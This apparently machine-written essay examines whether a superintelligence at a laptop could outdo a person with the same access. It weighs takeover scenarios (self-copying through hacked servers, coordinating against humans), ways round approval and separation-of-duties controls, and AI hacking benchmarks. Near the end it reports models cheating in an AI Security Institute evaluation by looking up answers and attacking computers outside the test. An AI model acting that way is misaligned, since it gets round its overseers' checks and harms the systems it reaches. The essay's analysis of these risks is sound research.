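# Whether a superintelligent system could achieve more through a computer than a person with the same access

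## Comparing a system with a person at the same computer

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. People have long argued about what such a system could do if it started with very little. For example, if a person and a superintelligence each got a laptop, an internet connection, an email account and $1,000, what could each of them achieve in a year?

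Some people expect a superintelligent system to achieve far more than a person at the same computer. They argue that it could do anything the person can do there, but faster, better and in many copies, and that so much of the world now runs through computers that a laptop would give it great power. Others expect the gap to shrink when the system needs something from the world outside the laptop, because intelligence does not remove mathematical, physical and institutional limits. For example, a bank's rules about who may release a payment apply however intelligent the customer is.

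The two sides are often comparing different things. The person could be a retired teacher or the head of a bank's fraud department, and the system could be one running program or a million. The comparison also lacks a definition of doing better.

### Speed, copies and skill

The system could have three advantages over the person. It could work faster (speed), run many times in parallel (copies), or do things that no person could do in any amount of time (skill). This division comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* describes the collective kind as broader than copies. It includes any system of interacting smaller minds, and adding more minds or organising them better improves it.

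These advantages help with different jobs. The same summary uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. But if the job were to check a thousand unrelated invoices, the ten people would do about as well as the fast person. Neither speed nor copies would help with a problem that a human mind would never solve, however long it had. That takes greater skill, which is the hardest advantage to define. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, compare speed to a processor's clock rate and the collective advantage of many copies to parallel computing. They say only that the quality advantage, skill, lacks a good definition and presumably emerges past some threshold of the other two.

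Copying a system also avoids the training that newly hired assistants need. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out that one can copy a system's memory along with its code, so each new copy starts with everything the original had learned.

### What "same access" leaves open

Same access means that the person and the system start with the same devices, network connection, accounts, money and permissions. Either could gain more access over a year. The person might earn money, hire someone, or persuade an employer to give them a job with broader permissions. The system might do the same, or break into other computers.

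Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, usefully separates an agent's intelligence from its control and knowledge. Luuk defines control as the set of actions the agent can carry out under its current permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. Anything the agent can read without extra permission counts as knowledge it already has. If it hacks into a database to read more, Luuk attributes the gain to increased control rather than intelligence. To compare the intelligence of two systems, Luuk gives both the same knowledge and computing budget and has each produce a ranked list of hypotheses. Each list is scored by how many of its hypotheses pass an agreed test, with higher-ranked hypotheses counting at least as much as lower-ranked ones.

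The laptop case doesn't specify a computing budget, so "same access" is ambiguous. Today's most capable AI systems run in data centres, and a superintelligence presumably would too, connected to the laptop. On a narrow reading, same access means the same screen and keyboard. The computing behind the system then counts as part of the system, as a brain is part of a person, and doesn't come out of the $1,000. On a broad reading, same access means the same total resources. If the system uses a million dollars' worth of computing over the year, the person also gets a million dollars, which they can spend on a staff of experts or on AI.

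The distinction matters because a system can be copied. Each copy needs its own computing power, and Genewein and colleagues are willing to count a collective of millions of running instances as a single superintelligence, so "one system at one laptop" may describe a workforce of millions. The narrow reading suits someone who guards a bank's website and wants to know what might come through a connection, while the broad reading suits someone who wants to know whether intelligence or money produced a result. The definition above follows the narrow reading, so any result that depends on many copies should be reported with the cost of the computing.

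Researchers who test AI systems against people face the same problem on a small scale. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in planning research experiments, 24 experienced researchers worked under the same time and computing budgets as the AI systems, with the same AI model to write their code. They had 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand to read up on the field, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This rule kept the experts' judgement their own, but it also left them with less help than a researcher at an ordinary computer, who could use AI for both. Other comparisons are more lopsided. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists medical diagnosis among the tasks where AI has passed the expert baseline. According to a note under the chart, the figures come from a vendor's preprint, and the physicians were generalists working without search, which a person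 at an ordinary computer would have.

### Who the person is

The human baseline is the person or group compared with the system, which can be one expert, a team, or people who use AI tools themselves. A good part of the dispute depends on this choice. A system might beat one expert at every task possible on a laptop and still lose to a bank's security team, a state, or people with their own AI.

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day data-science contest with 17 challenges from fields such as insurance, healthcare and retail banking. Eighty people in 29 teams took part, and they could use any AI tools they liked. The researchers later had three AI agents attempt the same challenges without human help. The agents would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th, with overall scores from 0.38 to 0.51, far above the median team's 0.156 but below those of the best teams.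 Luo and colleagues present this as evidence that human expertise remains essential, though someone else could use the same results to argue that AI beats most data-science teams.

Even the ranks are an imperfect measure of relative skill. The agents had ten minutes per challenge and the teams had ten days. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the contest ended, and teams scored zero on any challenge they skipped, which lowers the median for reasons that may have little to do with skill.

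The choice of human baseline matters even with only two people per task. Each task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) is to build a working AI agent for a business use. Two people attempted each task, with an AI coding assistant and a soft limit of four hours. The AI system did worse than the better of the two on most tasks, but across all attempts neither side was consistently ahead. The AI therefore loses if the baseline is the best human attempt, but could come close to a draw if the baseline is a typical one.

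Sometimes the baseline is a group, even though its name suggests one person. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "superforecaster level" in recent studies means the combined predictions of several expert forecasters.

Barak and Edelman think the relevant comparison is with people who have AI tools. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and one in which AI does everything. Whether adding a human to an AI improves results seems to vary with the task. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reports a melanoma study in which clinicians who saw the AI's output with explanations scored 0.071 higher than clinicians alone, but 0.033 lower than the AI alone. The combination did best on a coding benchmark in the same paper, where people working with an agent passed 31% of tasks, people alone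 19%, and the agent alone under 1%. Both results are for particular models, and a stronger agent could reverse the coding result.

The human baseline also rises as people use better AI. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, humans could always match a superintelligence by first building one and then asking it. They therefore fix the baseline in time. Under their definition, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. That is a much higher bar than exceeding the best humans. Anyone who adopts it has already granted, by definition, that the system out-thinks large organisations, so the remaining question is how much of that thinking turns into effects outside the computer.

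Anyone who claims that a system outperforms humans should, at a minimum, specify which humans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and what resources they could use. Arguments about superintelligence rarely include this much detail.

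### Three claims that people run together

"It could do more than a person at the same laptop" can mean any of these:

- (a) The system does what a person could do, but faster and more cheaply.
- (b) It reaches results that no single person could reach.
- (c) It reaches results that no organised group of people could reach.

People often offer evidence for (a) as if it were evidence for (c). Barak and Edelman, for example, recall that until the 1960s NASA used human "computers", people employed to do calculations, and that a $10 calculator now beats every human on earth at such work. But rooms full of those people did get the calculations done, so the calculator is evidence for (a) and, when there is a deadline, for (b). An ordinary laptop does more arithmetic in a second than a hall of human computers could do in a year, but that isn't evidence for (c) either, because an organised group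 today has laptops too.

The laptop case allows one year, so nobody could finish a job alone that needs three hundred years of one person's work. A company with a few hundred staff could, provided the work splits into parts. A system that finishes that kind of job through speed or copies has therefore shown only (b). If every step needs the result of the one before, extra staff don't help, and a fast enough system could finish before any organisation did. So speed alone can reach (c) on some jobs. Skill could too, on problems that no number of people can solve. Copies can reach (c) only if they outnumber the people and AI systems that rivals can hire or run, which depends at least as much on money as on intelligence.

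### Four questions for every route

A route is a way from a computer to an effect in the world. The system, or the person, can break into other computers, move money, work on people, or set physical processes going. For each route there are four things to ask:

1. What do the best people already get by it?
2. Which of the three advantages would raise that?
3. Which step do mathematics, matter or another party's approval fix?
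4. Can somebody reverse the result after noticing it?

The first question sets a realistic baseline. Criminals, companies and governments already use all of these routes, so a system that only matched them could do a lot without any new skill. Researchers can partly answer the second question by measurement when it concerns breaking into computers, where today's AI systems already show real ability, but for most other routes they still have to rely on argument.

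Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any intelligence: experiments that nobody can simulate well enough have to run in real time, building things takes time and energy, and some computations are too large to finish. They add that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular feat is possible. For example, the computational limits are often worst-case limits, and approximate solutions often work well in practice.

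Approval is a different sort of limit because people design it. An approval step requires a second person, an institution or a separate device to agree before an action takes effect. Three ideas from computer security explain how these steps work. Authentication checks that whoever is asking is who they claim to be, using a password, a code on a phone or a fingerprint. Least privilege means that each account can do only what its user's job requires. For example, a clerk who pays a company's suppliers has a login that can prepare those payments but cannot change the payroll. Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone, so the clerk prepares the payment and a manager releases it.

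A thief with the clerk's password may get past authentication, but still cannot do more than the clerk could and still needs the manager's approval where the clerk would. Luuk lists least privilege, separation of duties, and approvals that require a piece of hardware among the ways to reduce an agent's control. How well these measures work against a superintelligence depends on whether it could also deceive the manager or find a flaw in the software that enforces them.

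Reversal means undoing an action after somebody detects it, for example by recalling a payment. A bank can freeze an account within minutes of an alarm, but nobody can make readers forget a leaked document. Reversal also depends on somebody noticing in time, and a system that works a hundred times faster than the person watching it can do a hundred times as much before the alarm as that person could.

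## Why a system might do more with the same access, and why it might not

A capable person with a laptop and an internet connection can already do a great deal. They can take a remote job, pay strangers to run errands in a city they have never visited, and start a company without meeting anyone who works for it. The case for expecting far more from a superintelligence starts here. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

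1. A person at an ordinary computer can earn money, recruit people and gain access to other computers.
2. A superintelligence could do anything at that computer that the person could do.
3. It would do these things faster, in more copies, or with more skill.
4. More speed, copies or skill would bring much larger results.
5. Those results, such as money and servers, would help it get more of the same.

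The conclusion is that the system would end the year with far more power than the person.

Most of the disagreement is about whether better thinking keeps bringing larger results, and whether those results build on each other.

The argument doesn't depend on the system's goals. Katja Grace's essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by the research group AI Impacts, treats whether AI systems would have bad goals and whether such systems could take control from humans as separate questions. In the case Grace criticises, the systems that could take control are "of a scale likely to occur". This claim is about a whole set of systems, so it depends partly on how many there are.

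### The case for a large advantage

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) summarises the best-known version of the argument, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a system whose "cognitive superpowers" would let it design better AI systems, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, make a fortune quickly, plan better than any human, and develop cheap weapons that overpower human armies.

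The problem with the list as an argument is that it names most of these abilities by their results. Saying that a system can hack into software across the world assumes that it can get past whatever protects that software, so the list gives someone who doubts that intelligence would get it that far no reason to change their mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimate how much faster than a human a machine could think. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, they note that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, a transistor is ten million times faster than a neuron. They suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, the pulse that a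 neuron sends, which would still let a machine think 10,000 times faster than a human. At that speed, it could do about 27 years of human thinking while it waited a day for a bank to reply.

The estimate is about what existing transistors physically allow. It isn't a forecast, and it is a long way from a design for such a mind. The thousand operations cover the information that a spike carries but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that computation needed well over a thousand steps in a row, but they say scientists have no agreed figure.

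Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a small lead might be enough, because groups of humans have often turned modest advantages in science, technology and planning into dominance over other groups, even though their brains didn't differ much. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors. This is an odd example of what a better brain would do, because the conquistadors arrived with guns and steel that other people had taken generations to develop, and with diseases that nobody had planned. A conquistador who arrived with nothing would have needed decades to make a musket. The example shows that a technological lead can decide a contest between equally intelligent groups, but under "same access" the system starts with no tools that the person lacks, so it would first have to gain that lead using a laptop.

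A more modest version of the argument needs no new technology. Suppose a system thinks ten times as fast as a top hacker, does ten times as many things at once, has read most of the research on computer security, and tries to bring down most of a country's critical infrastructure. If the work divides well, the system can do the work of about a hundred top hackers, plus whatever its reading adds. Several governments employ more hackers than that. Perhaps those governments could already do it and hold back because they fear retaliation. Or perhaps a hundred hackers aren't enough, and the system's reading would have to make up the difference. Most infrastructure still works, which is compatible with both explanations.

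### How many copies the training computers could run

Karnofsky argues that AI systems would be dangerous in large enough numbers, even if each could do only roughly what a human working remotely could do. His figures build on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI system and to run it.

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The rest is division:

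- 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 3.2 × 10^8 years.

Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age, and more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google.

The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio between the computing needed to train the system and the computing needed to run it. Karnofsky assumed that training would take ten times the report's central estimate of the computing available in 2036, and that running the system would take one tenth of the report's central estimate for running it. He says the central assumptions, under which the system arrives later, would give even more copies.

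A higher running cost alone would reduce the number of workers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests assuming, for the sake of argument, that an AI remote worker needs one H100, a chip used in data centres. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, ten times Karnofsky's figure, so the same budget would still run about 30 million workers. They would need about 30 million chips. At roughly 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw more than 20 gigawatts, about as much as twenty large nuclear reactors produce, so the laptop and the $1,000 have little bearing on an operation of this size.

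With the same total computing power, running copies faster would mean running fewer of them. A copy that runs 10,000 times faster, the speed Yudkowsky and Soares describe, needs at least 10,000 times as much computing per second. At that speed, there would be enough computing power for at most 30,000 copies instead of 300 million.

Karnofsky's argument therefore changes what "same access" means. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. That would be worth worrying about, but it compares one population with another, and we would expect 300 million people with laptops to do more than one person with a laptop. On the narrow reading, which counts the computing as part of the system, Karnofsky is right that the system could do far more. On the broad reading, the humans also get 10^30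 FLOP and could run AI workers of their own.

This is why he needs a further assumption, which he states openly, that AI systems around the world coordinate against humans, including most of the ones humans are using for help. Without it, some of the copies would be helping humans.

He also argues that even if humans allowed very few copies, a single system could break into enough servers to make a few more copies of itself, recruit some human allies, earn money and rent more servers. He borrows Carl Shulman's description of this world, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who can pay for a lot of computing can run a lot of AIs, so a small start might be enough.

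Some made-up numbers show how this could work. If a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour, $1,000 keeps one copy running for 500 hours, or about three weeks. If the copy earns $20 an hour, each hour of work pays for ten hours of running, and the number of copies could grow very quickly.

A system that sold its copies' work to pay for more copies might not be able to keep growing this way for long. It would need an account to receive payment and customers for every copy, and each added copy would push down the price that all of them could charge. The system could still get from a laptop to a large workforce, but only if it succeeded at earning money, recruiting people and breaking into other computers, which sceptics doubt it could do.

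### Whether intelligence brings power

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, argues that a lack of intelligence isn't what holds back economic growth today. He describes a talk in which an engineer at a leading AI firm suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. People already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but cities fail to build one because residents don't want to pay more, water workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, business owners don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligence might understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them.

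The example is good, but "no way" is too strong. Many cities with residents, unions and finance ministers have built decent water systems. People got them built by bargaining, compensating the losers and winning elections, and a superintelligent system could help with some of that from a laptop. The objection still holds in part, because each of these people can say no, and the system's faster thinking won't make them answer any sooner. Fukuyama is also writing about growth, which needs many people to cooperate, while somebody who only wanted to do damage would need far fewer.

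Another objection is that controlling anything large takes workers, land, raw materials and infrastructure, and a system at a laptop starts with none of these. The usual reply is that money can buy them, and that people already earn money online and use it to hire others.

This reply is more convincing for small tasks than for building an army. Karnofsky thinks that a large enough population of AIs could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Even with a trillion dollars, they would find it hard to hide the work. In most rich countries a large factory needs permits, and officials will want to meet whoever runs it and know what it makes. The workers will wonder too, and some of them will report it. An uninhabited island has no neighbours to ask questions, but it also has no port, and governments would notice the ships. Many small workshops might escape notice for longer,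 but they would struggle to make anything big enough to win a war.

In Karnofsky's stronger scenario, people hand the equipment over to AI. He expects companies to use AI throughout the economy because it's profitable, and thinks AIs may end up operating large numbers of robots and weapons. This could happen, but the system would then have far more access than a person at a laptop, so we can't use the scenario to judge what intelligence adds when access is equal.

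That leads to the objection that power depends on what others permit, or on what Luuk calls control. The best reply is that people can make bad decisions about what to permit. A firm that never lets an AI spend money may lose business to one that does, so firms could loosen permissions just as the systems become more capable. A system might also persuade or pay somebody who has the permission it lacks. The objection is therefore convincing about what a particular account can do today, but much less convincing as a prediction about the next ten years.

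### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A good part of what people know at work isn't on the internet. For example, a technician on an old production line may know which valve sticks in cold weather, and may never have told anyone. More broadly, Fukuyama says designers develop products by trying something, failing and changing the design, and he thinks no amount of intelligence could replace this with simulation.

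In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin says she used to doubt that machine-learning models were on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She now expects the industry to create fully intelligent minds sooner or later, but still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

In business, too, sometimes the only way to learn whether a product will sell is to buy some and offer it for sale, and selling ten doesn't prove that a thousand would sell.

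A system could still acquire unwritten knowledge by emailing the technician, reading the maintenance records, or paying someone to test a design, and it could then pass on what it learned to every copy of itself. So the need for unwritten knowledge is more likely to delay the system than to stop it, and the length of the delay depends on the technician, the customers and the machines.

Maciej Ceglowski raised a related difficulty in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk on his website Idle Words. He noted that before he could give the talk, he had to grow up, go to school, attend university and live for a while. An AI could improve itself at electronic speed, he pointed out, only if it could move to a redesigned version of itself without relearning everything on a human timescale. Copying a system preserves what it has learned, but a redesigned system isn't a copy and may need to learn some things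 again.

People also disagree about whether one system could be good at enough things. In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argues against AI doom, one participant lists abilities such as engineering, researching new technologies, running large organisations and communicating with people, and says they are much the same as those needed to run a multinational company, which people will presumably want AI to do. The reply is that an agent would have to be close to the best at all of them to conquer the world, which is very unlikely for an AI because it is very unlikely for a human.

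Human limits are weak evidence of a system's limits. One person can't master every field, largely because each takes years to learn. A company gets around this by hiring specialists, and a system could do it by training different copies in different fields or one copy in all of them. Still, the critic could be right if the system lacks even one important ability. A system that was superb at engineering but bad at judging whom to trust could fail early.

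### Where more intelligence stops helping

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes two kinds of task at which a superintelligence could beat people only slightly. Some tasks, like tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and others are so hard that even a superintelligence couldn't do them well. The hard tasks include some predictions about the human brain and other chaotic systems.

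Extra intelligence can stop helping when predictions are limited by measurement, as in weather forecasting. Weather is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Thinking harder about the same measurements may not extend it at all.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader argued that intelligence is about steering events, which is often possible without predicting them. People cope with bad forecasts by preparing for whatever weather comes. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, without calculating its whole path.

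This is a good reply, and it changes the question to how the system could steer events. A pinball player can use the flippers, and people can prepare for the weather with roofs, drains and coats. A system with a laptop can steer events only through the accounts, money and people it can reach, so its advantage from steering depends on access in a way that its advantage from thinking doesn't. The same reader points out that even a system that only answers questions could choose its answers to influence people, which would give it some control, though only over people who listen.

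Other limits come from physics and mathematics. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, argues that many subjects, including history, turbulence and ecology, can only be learned fact by fact, and that nobody has recorded most of those facts. Better computers would still face physical limits, since signals can't travel faster than light and components can't shrink forever. Raye also cites Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information.

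These limits are real, but at least the last one is a long way off. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Even if every operation in Karnofsky's estimate for running a human-level system erased ten thousand bits, the minimum power would be only about three thousandths of a watt, while a human brain uses up to 20 watts. General limits in mathematics can matter just as little in practice. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, but anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will stop.

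Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss than physical limits, because a system could run into them much sooner. In his working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis that self-improving systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

How much a system gains from repeated self-improvement depends heavily on whether the gains shrink. If each round makes the system 10% better, it is 117 times better after 50 rounds. If each round brings only nine tenths of the previous round's gain (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), it is only about 2.6 times better after 50 rounds, and further rounds add almost nothing. The first few rounds look much alike in both cases, so early progress can't show which case applies.

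Those who expect a large advantage have two replies. Yudkowsky and Soares think that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough, and Karnofsky's argument relies on more copies rather than more intelligent ones. Neither reply depends on runaway self-improvement, but both work only if the extra ability or copies keep producing more in the world, and a thousand copies looking for underpriced shares, for example, will often find the same ones.

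### A Being with only human tools

One thought experiment tries to isolate the effect of intelligence by asking what a Being with an IQ of 300 could do that people can't, if it had only a human's tools and access. The number doesn't mean much, because IQ scores rank people against each other, and 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above average, a score for about one person in 10^40.

A superintelligent system could presumably prove new theorems and write excellent software. But some problems need measurements that nobody has taken. Maintaining complex infrastructure, like a city's power grid, takes knowledge of that particular grid. Making a new material requires physically moving molecules. Many plans work only after several rounds of trial and correction, and some systems are too chaotic or complex to simulate well. A superintelligent system would have to wait for experiments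 to finish, as people do, though it might choose better experiments and need fewer.

A digital system might achieve more than a person with the same access because it wouldn't be confined to human tools. Instead of reading a screen and typing, it can call other programs directly, write and run code while it works on a problem, and perhaps reorganise the computing it runs on.

For work done entirely inside computers, this reply is right, and the thought experiment understates what the system could do. A programmer might test a few dozen versions of a program in a day, while a system connected directly to the testing software could try thousands and learn from every failure. At that speed, the Being's need for trial and correction hardly slows it down.

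The system gains much less elsewhere. A direct connection to the grid operator's website still reaches the same account with the same permissions. It doesn't let the system move objects, or take measurements unless somebody has already put the instrument online. To reorganise its own computing, the system would also need permissions in a data centre, which the person at the laptop doesn't have. A system that starts with those permissions doesn't have the same access as the person, and if it has to obtain them, the report needs to explain how it could.

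### What human success and failure can tell us

People on both sides argue from what humans have or haven't managed to do. Sceptics sometimes reason that if no person has done something, it can't be done. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the standard answer, that a chimp might feel safe from humans at the top of a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

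The chimp's mistake is to assume that the methods it knows are the only ones, and people can make the same mistake. People may not have done something because physics forbids it, because nobody has tried, because it would take one person three hundred years, or because it needs an idea nobody has had yet. Only the first of these reasons would necessarily stop a superintelligence.

But the chimp example proves less than it seems to, because the human in it has much better access. Chainsaws and helicopters depend on mines, refineries and factories, and on the work of a great many people over a long time. A naked human alone in the forest for a year, with only what the chimp has, could probably make a ladder and perhaps a bow, but certainly not a helicopter, however clearly they could imagine one. Greater intelligence does find methods that the chimp would never foresee, but within that year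 the human could use only those that work with materials found in the forest.

The example also can't show that any particular feat is possible, because someone could tell the same story about a perpetual-motion machine, which even a superintelligence couldn't build.

The opposite inference goes from what people have done to what a system would do, for example that a superintelligence could make a billion dollars with a laptop because a person can make a million. This is sound when only working time limited the person. A contract translator can translate only so many contracts in a day, and a faster translator with enough customers earns more.

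In many other cases, something else set the limit. A company that pays a $10,000 reward for finding a particular software flaw pays it once, whether one hacker or a million copies were looking. A new product can't sell to more people than want it. The successes that people remember are also a biased sample. For each person who made a million dollars from a laptop, many others with similar talent tried and failed, partly through bad luck. The role of luck may even help the system, which could make a thousand attempts where a person makes three, but only if it could afford the failures and they didn't make banks and customers suspicious.

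Human successes and failures show that achieving a goal through a computer is possible but hard. They don't show how much more a system could achieve if it were faster, more skilled or run as more copies.

### What the argument leaves to evidence

Epoch AI similarly complains that, in debates over AI and the future in general, people have thought much more about how good AIs might be than about how hard it would be to develop specific technologies. It proposes choosing one technology and defining it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself, and then stating some assumptions about the AI, such as the number of workers, their speed and the physical equipment they control.

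The laptop question would also benefit from being more specific, because "Could it become very powerful?" is too vague to test. "Could ten copies working at human speed turn $1,000 into $10 million in a year without stealing?" at least has an answer, though the answer might change with ten thousand copies, or if stealing were allowed.

Evidence could settle several things that the general argument assumes. If ten times as many copies get nearly ten times the result on some route, Karnofsky's numbers matter a great deal there, but if they get hardly more, the case has to rest on skill. It would also help to know where attempts fail. An attempt that fails because nobody found the flaw in some software might succeed with a better system, while one that fails because a second person refused to sign might fail again unless the better system is also better at persuading that person. Judging whether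 one copy could grow into many would require knowing how much a copy earns compared with what it costs to run, and how long it keeps earning before somebody shuts it down.

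## How AI systems compare with skilled people at breaking into computers

People already break into computers on a large scale without AI. In 2017, the Chinese military broke into Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, and took personal information about 147 million people over four months. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security writer Bruce Schneier uses this case to explain vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that an attacker can deliberately trigger and exploit. He predicts that AI systems will find and exploit such mistakes with unprecedented speed, scale and scope.

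Researchers can partly test this prediction by comparing AI systems with penetration testers, skilled people whom companies hire to attack their networks and report the flaws.

### Ten professionals and an AI on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the laptop comparison. Ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for flaws in a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines and real users. Participants had an account with a student's permissions, and the agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine as the people. The people received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours of active work over four days. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, which divides the job among many AI sub-agents, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

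Each flaw earned points for how hard it was to find and exploit, plus between one and eight points for how serious it was. Some of the results were:

| Place | Tester | Flaws reported | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Person | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Person | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
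| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten people. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring, since it would also have come second if scored only on the seriousness of the flaws it found, and third if scored only on their difficulty or on the number of valid flaws. The software around the model mattered a lot. GPT-5 beat five people inside ARTEMIS, two inside Codex and none inside CyAgent. Two other agents refused the task, and another stalled early.

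Lin and colleagues say that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh and nearly half of its reports were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Someone also has to check ARTEMIS's reports for false alarms, because it reported failed logins as successful. Eight of the ten people had no false alarms.

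People were better at anything that needed a graphical interface. Eight of them found a way to take control of a Windows machine through its web interface, but ARTEMIS reported two lesser problems there and moved on. The best people also tended to use a flaw to get further into the network. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests its main difficulty was noticing them.

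ARTEMIS was better than the people at following several leads at once, with up to eight sub-agents working in parallel. One person noted a vulnerable server and never came back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also got into an old server that the people had given up on because their browsers couldn't load its page.

The study supports claim (a), that a system does what a person could do but faster and more cheaply, though the best agent was hardly cheaper. It doesn't support claim (b), that a system achieves more than any single person could, because a person did best. It also doesn't support claim (c), that a system achieves more than any organised group could. The ten people together found 49 different flaws, and the best run of ARTEMIS found nine. Ten runs might have found many more flaws, or mostly the same nine.

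The conditions were also unusual. Penetration tests normally last one or two weeks, and the university's IT staff knew about this one and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked. Ten people are too few for firm statistics. The models are now old, and later ones have done much better on other tests.

### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

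AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

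These results support (a). AISI estimates that one skilled person could do the job in half a working week, so finishing it doesn't show that a model can do more than a person.

The ranges are also easier than most real networks. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. This last difference could matter a great deal in a long attack. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then ended the attack, even a model that never failed a step would complete the attack only about 19% of the time.

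AISI also gives models many shorter tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

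The test has too few hard tasks, so it is hard to tell how much better the models are. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the models could process to make them fail more often. A model that gets everything right could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Most of the human times are also estimates, not measurements. Because AISI defines the tasks by how long a human expert needs, success at them can only support (a).

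Some of the scores may be too high because models cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one AISI study broke the rules, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. For example, they looked up answers online or attacked computers outside the test. AISI considers these figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Looking up an answer doesn't show that a model can break into anything, while breaking into the computer running the test shows some skill, though at a different task from the one AISI meant to score.

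### A hardened network with no planted way in

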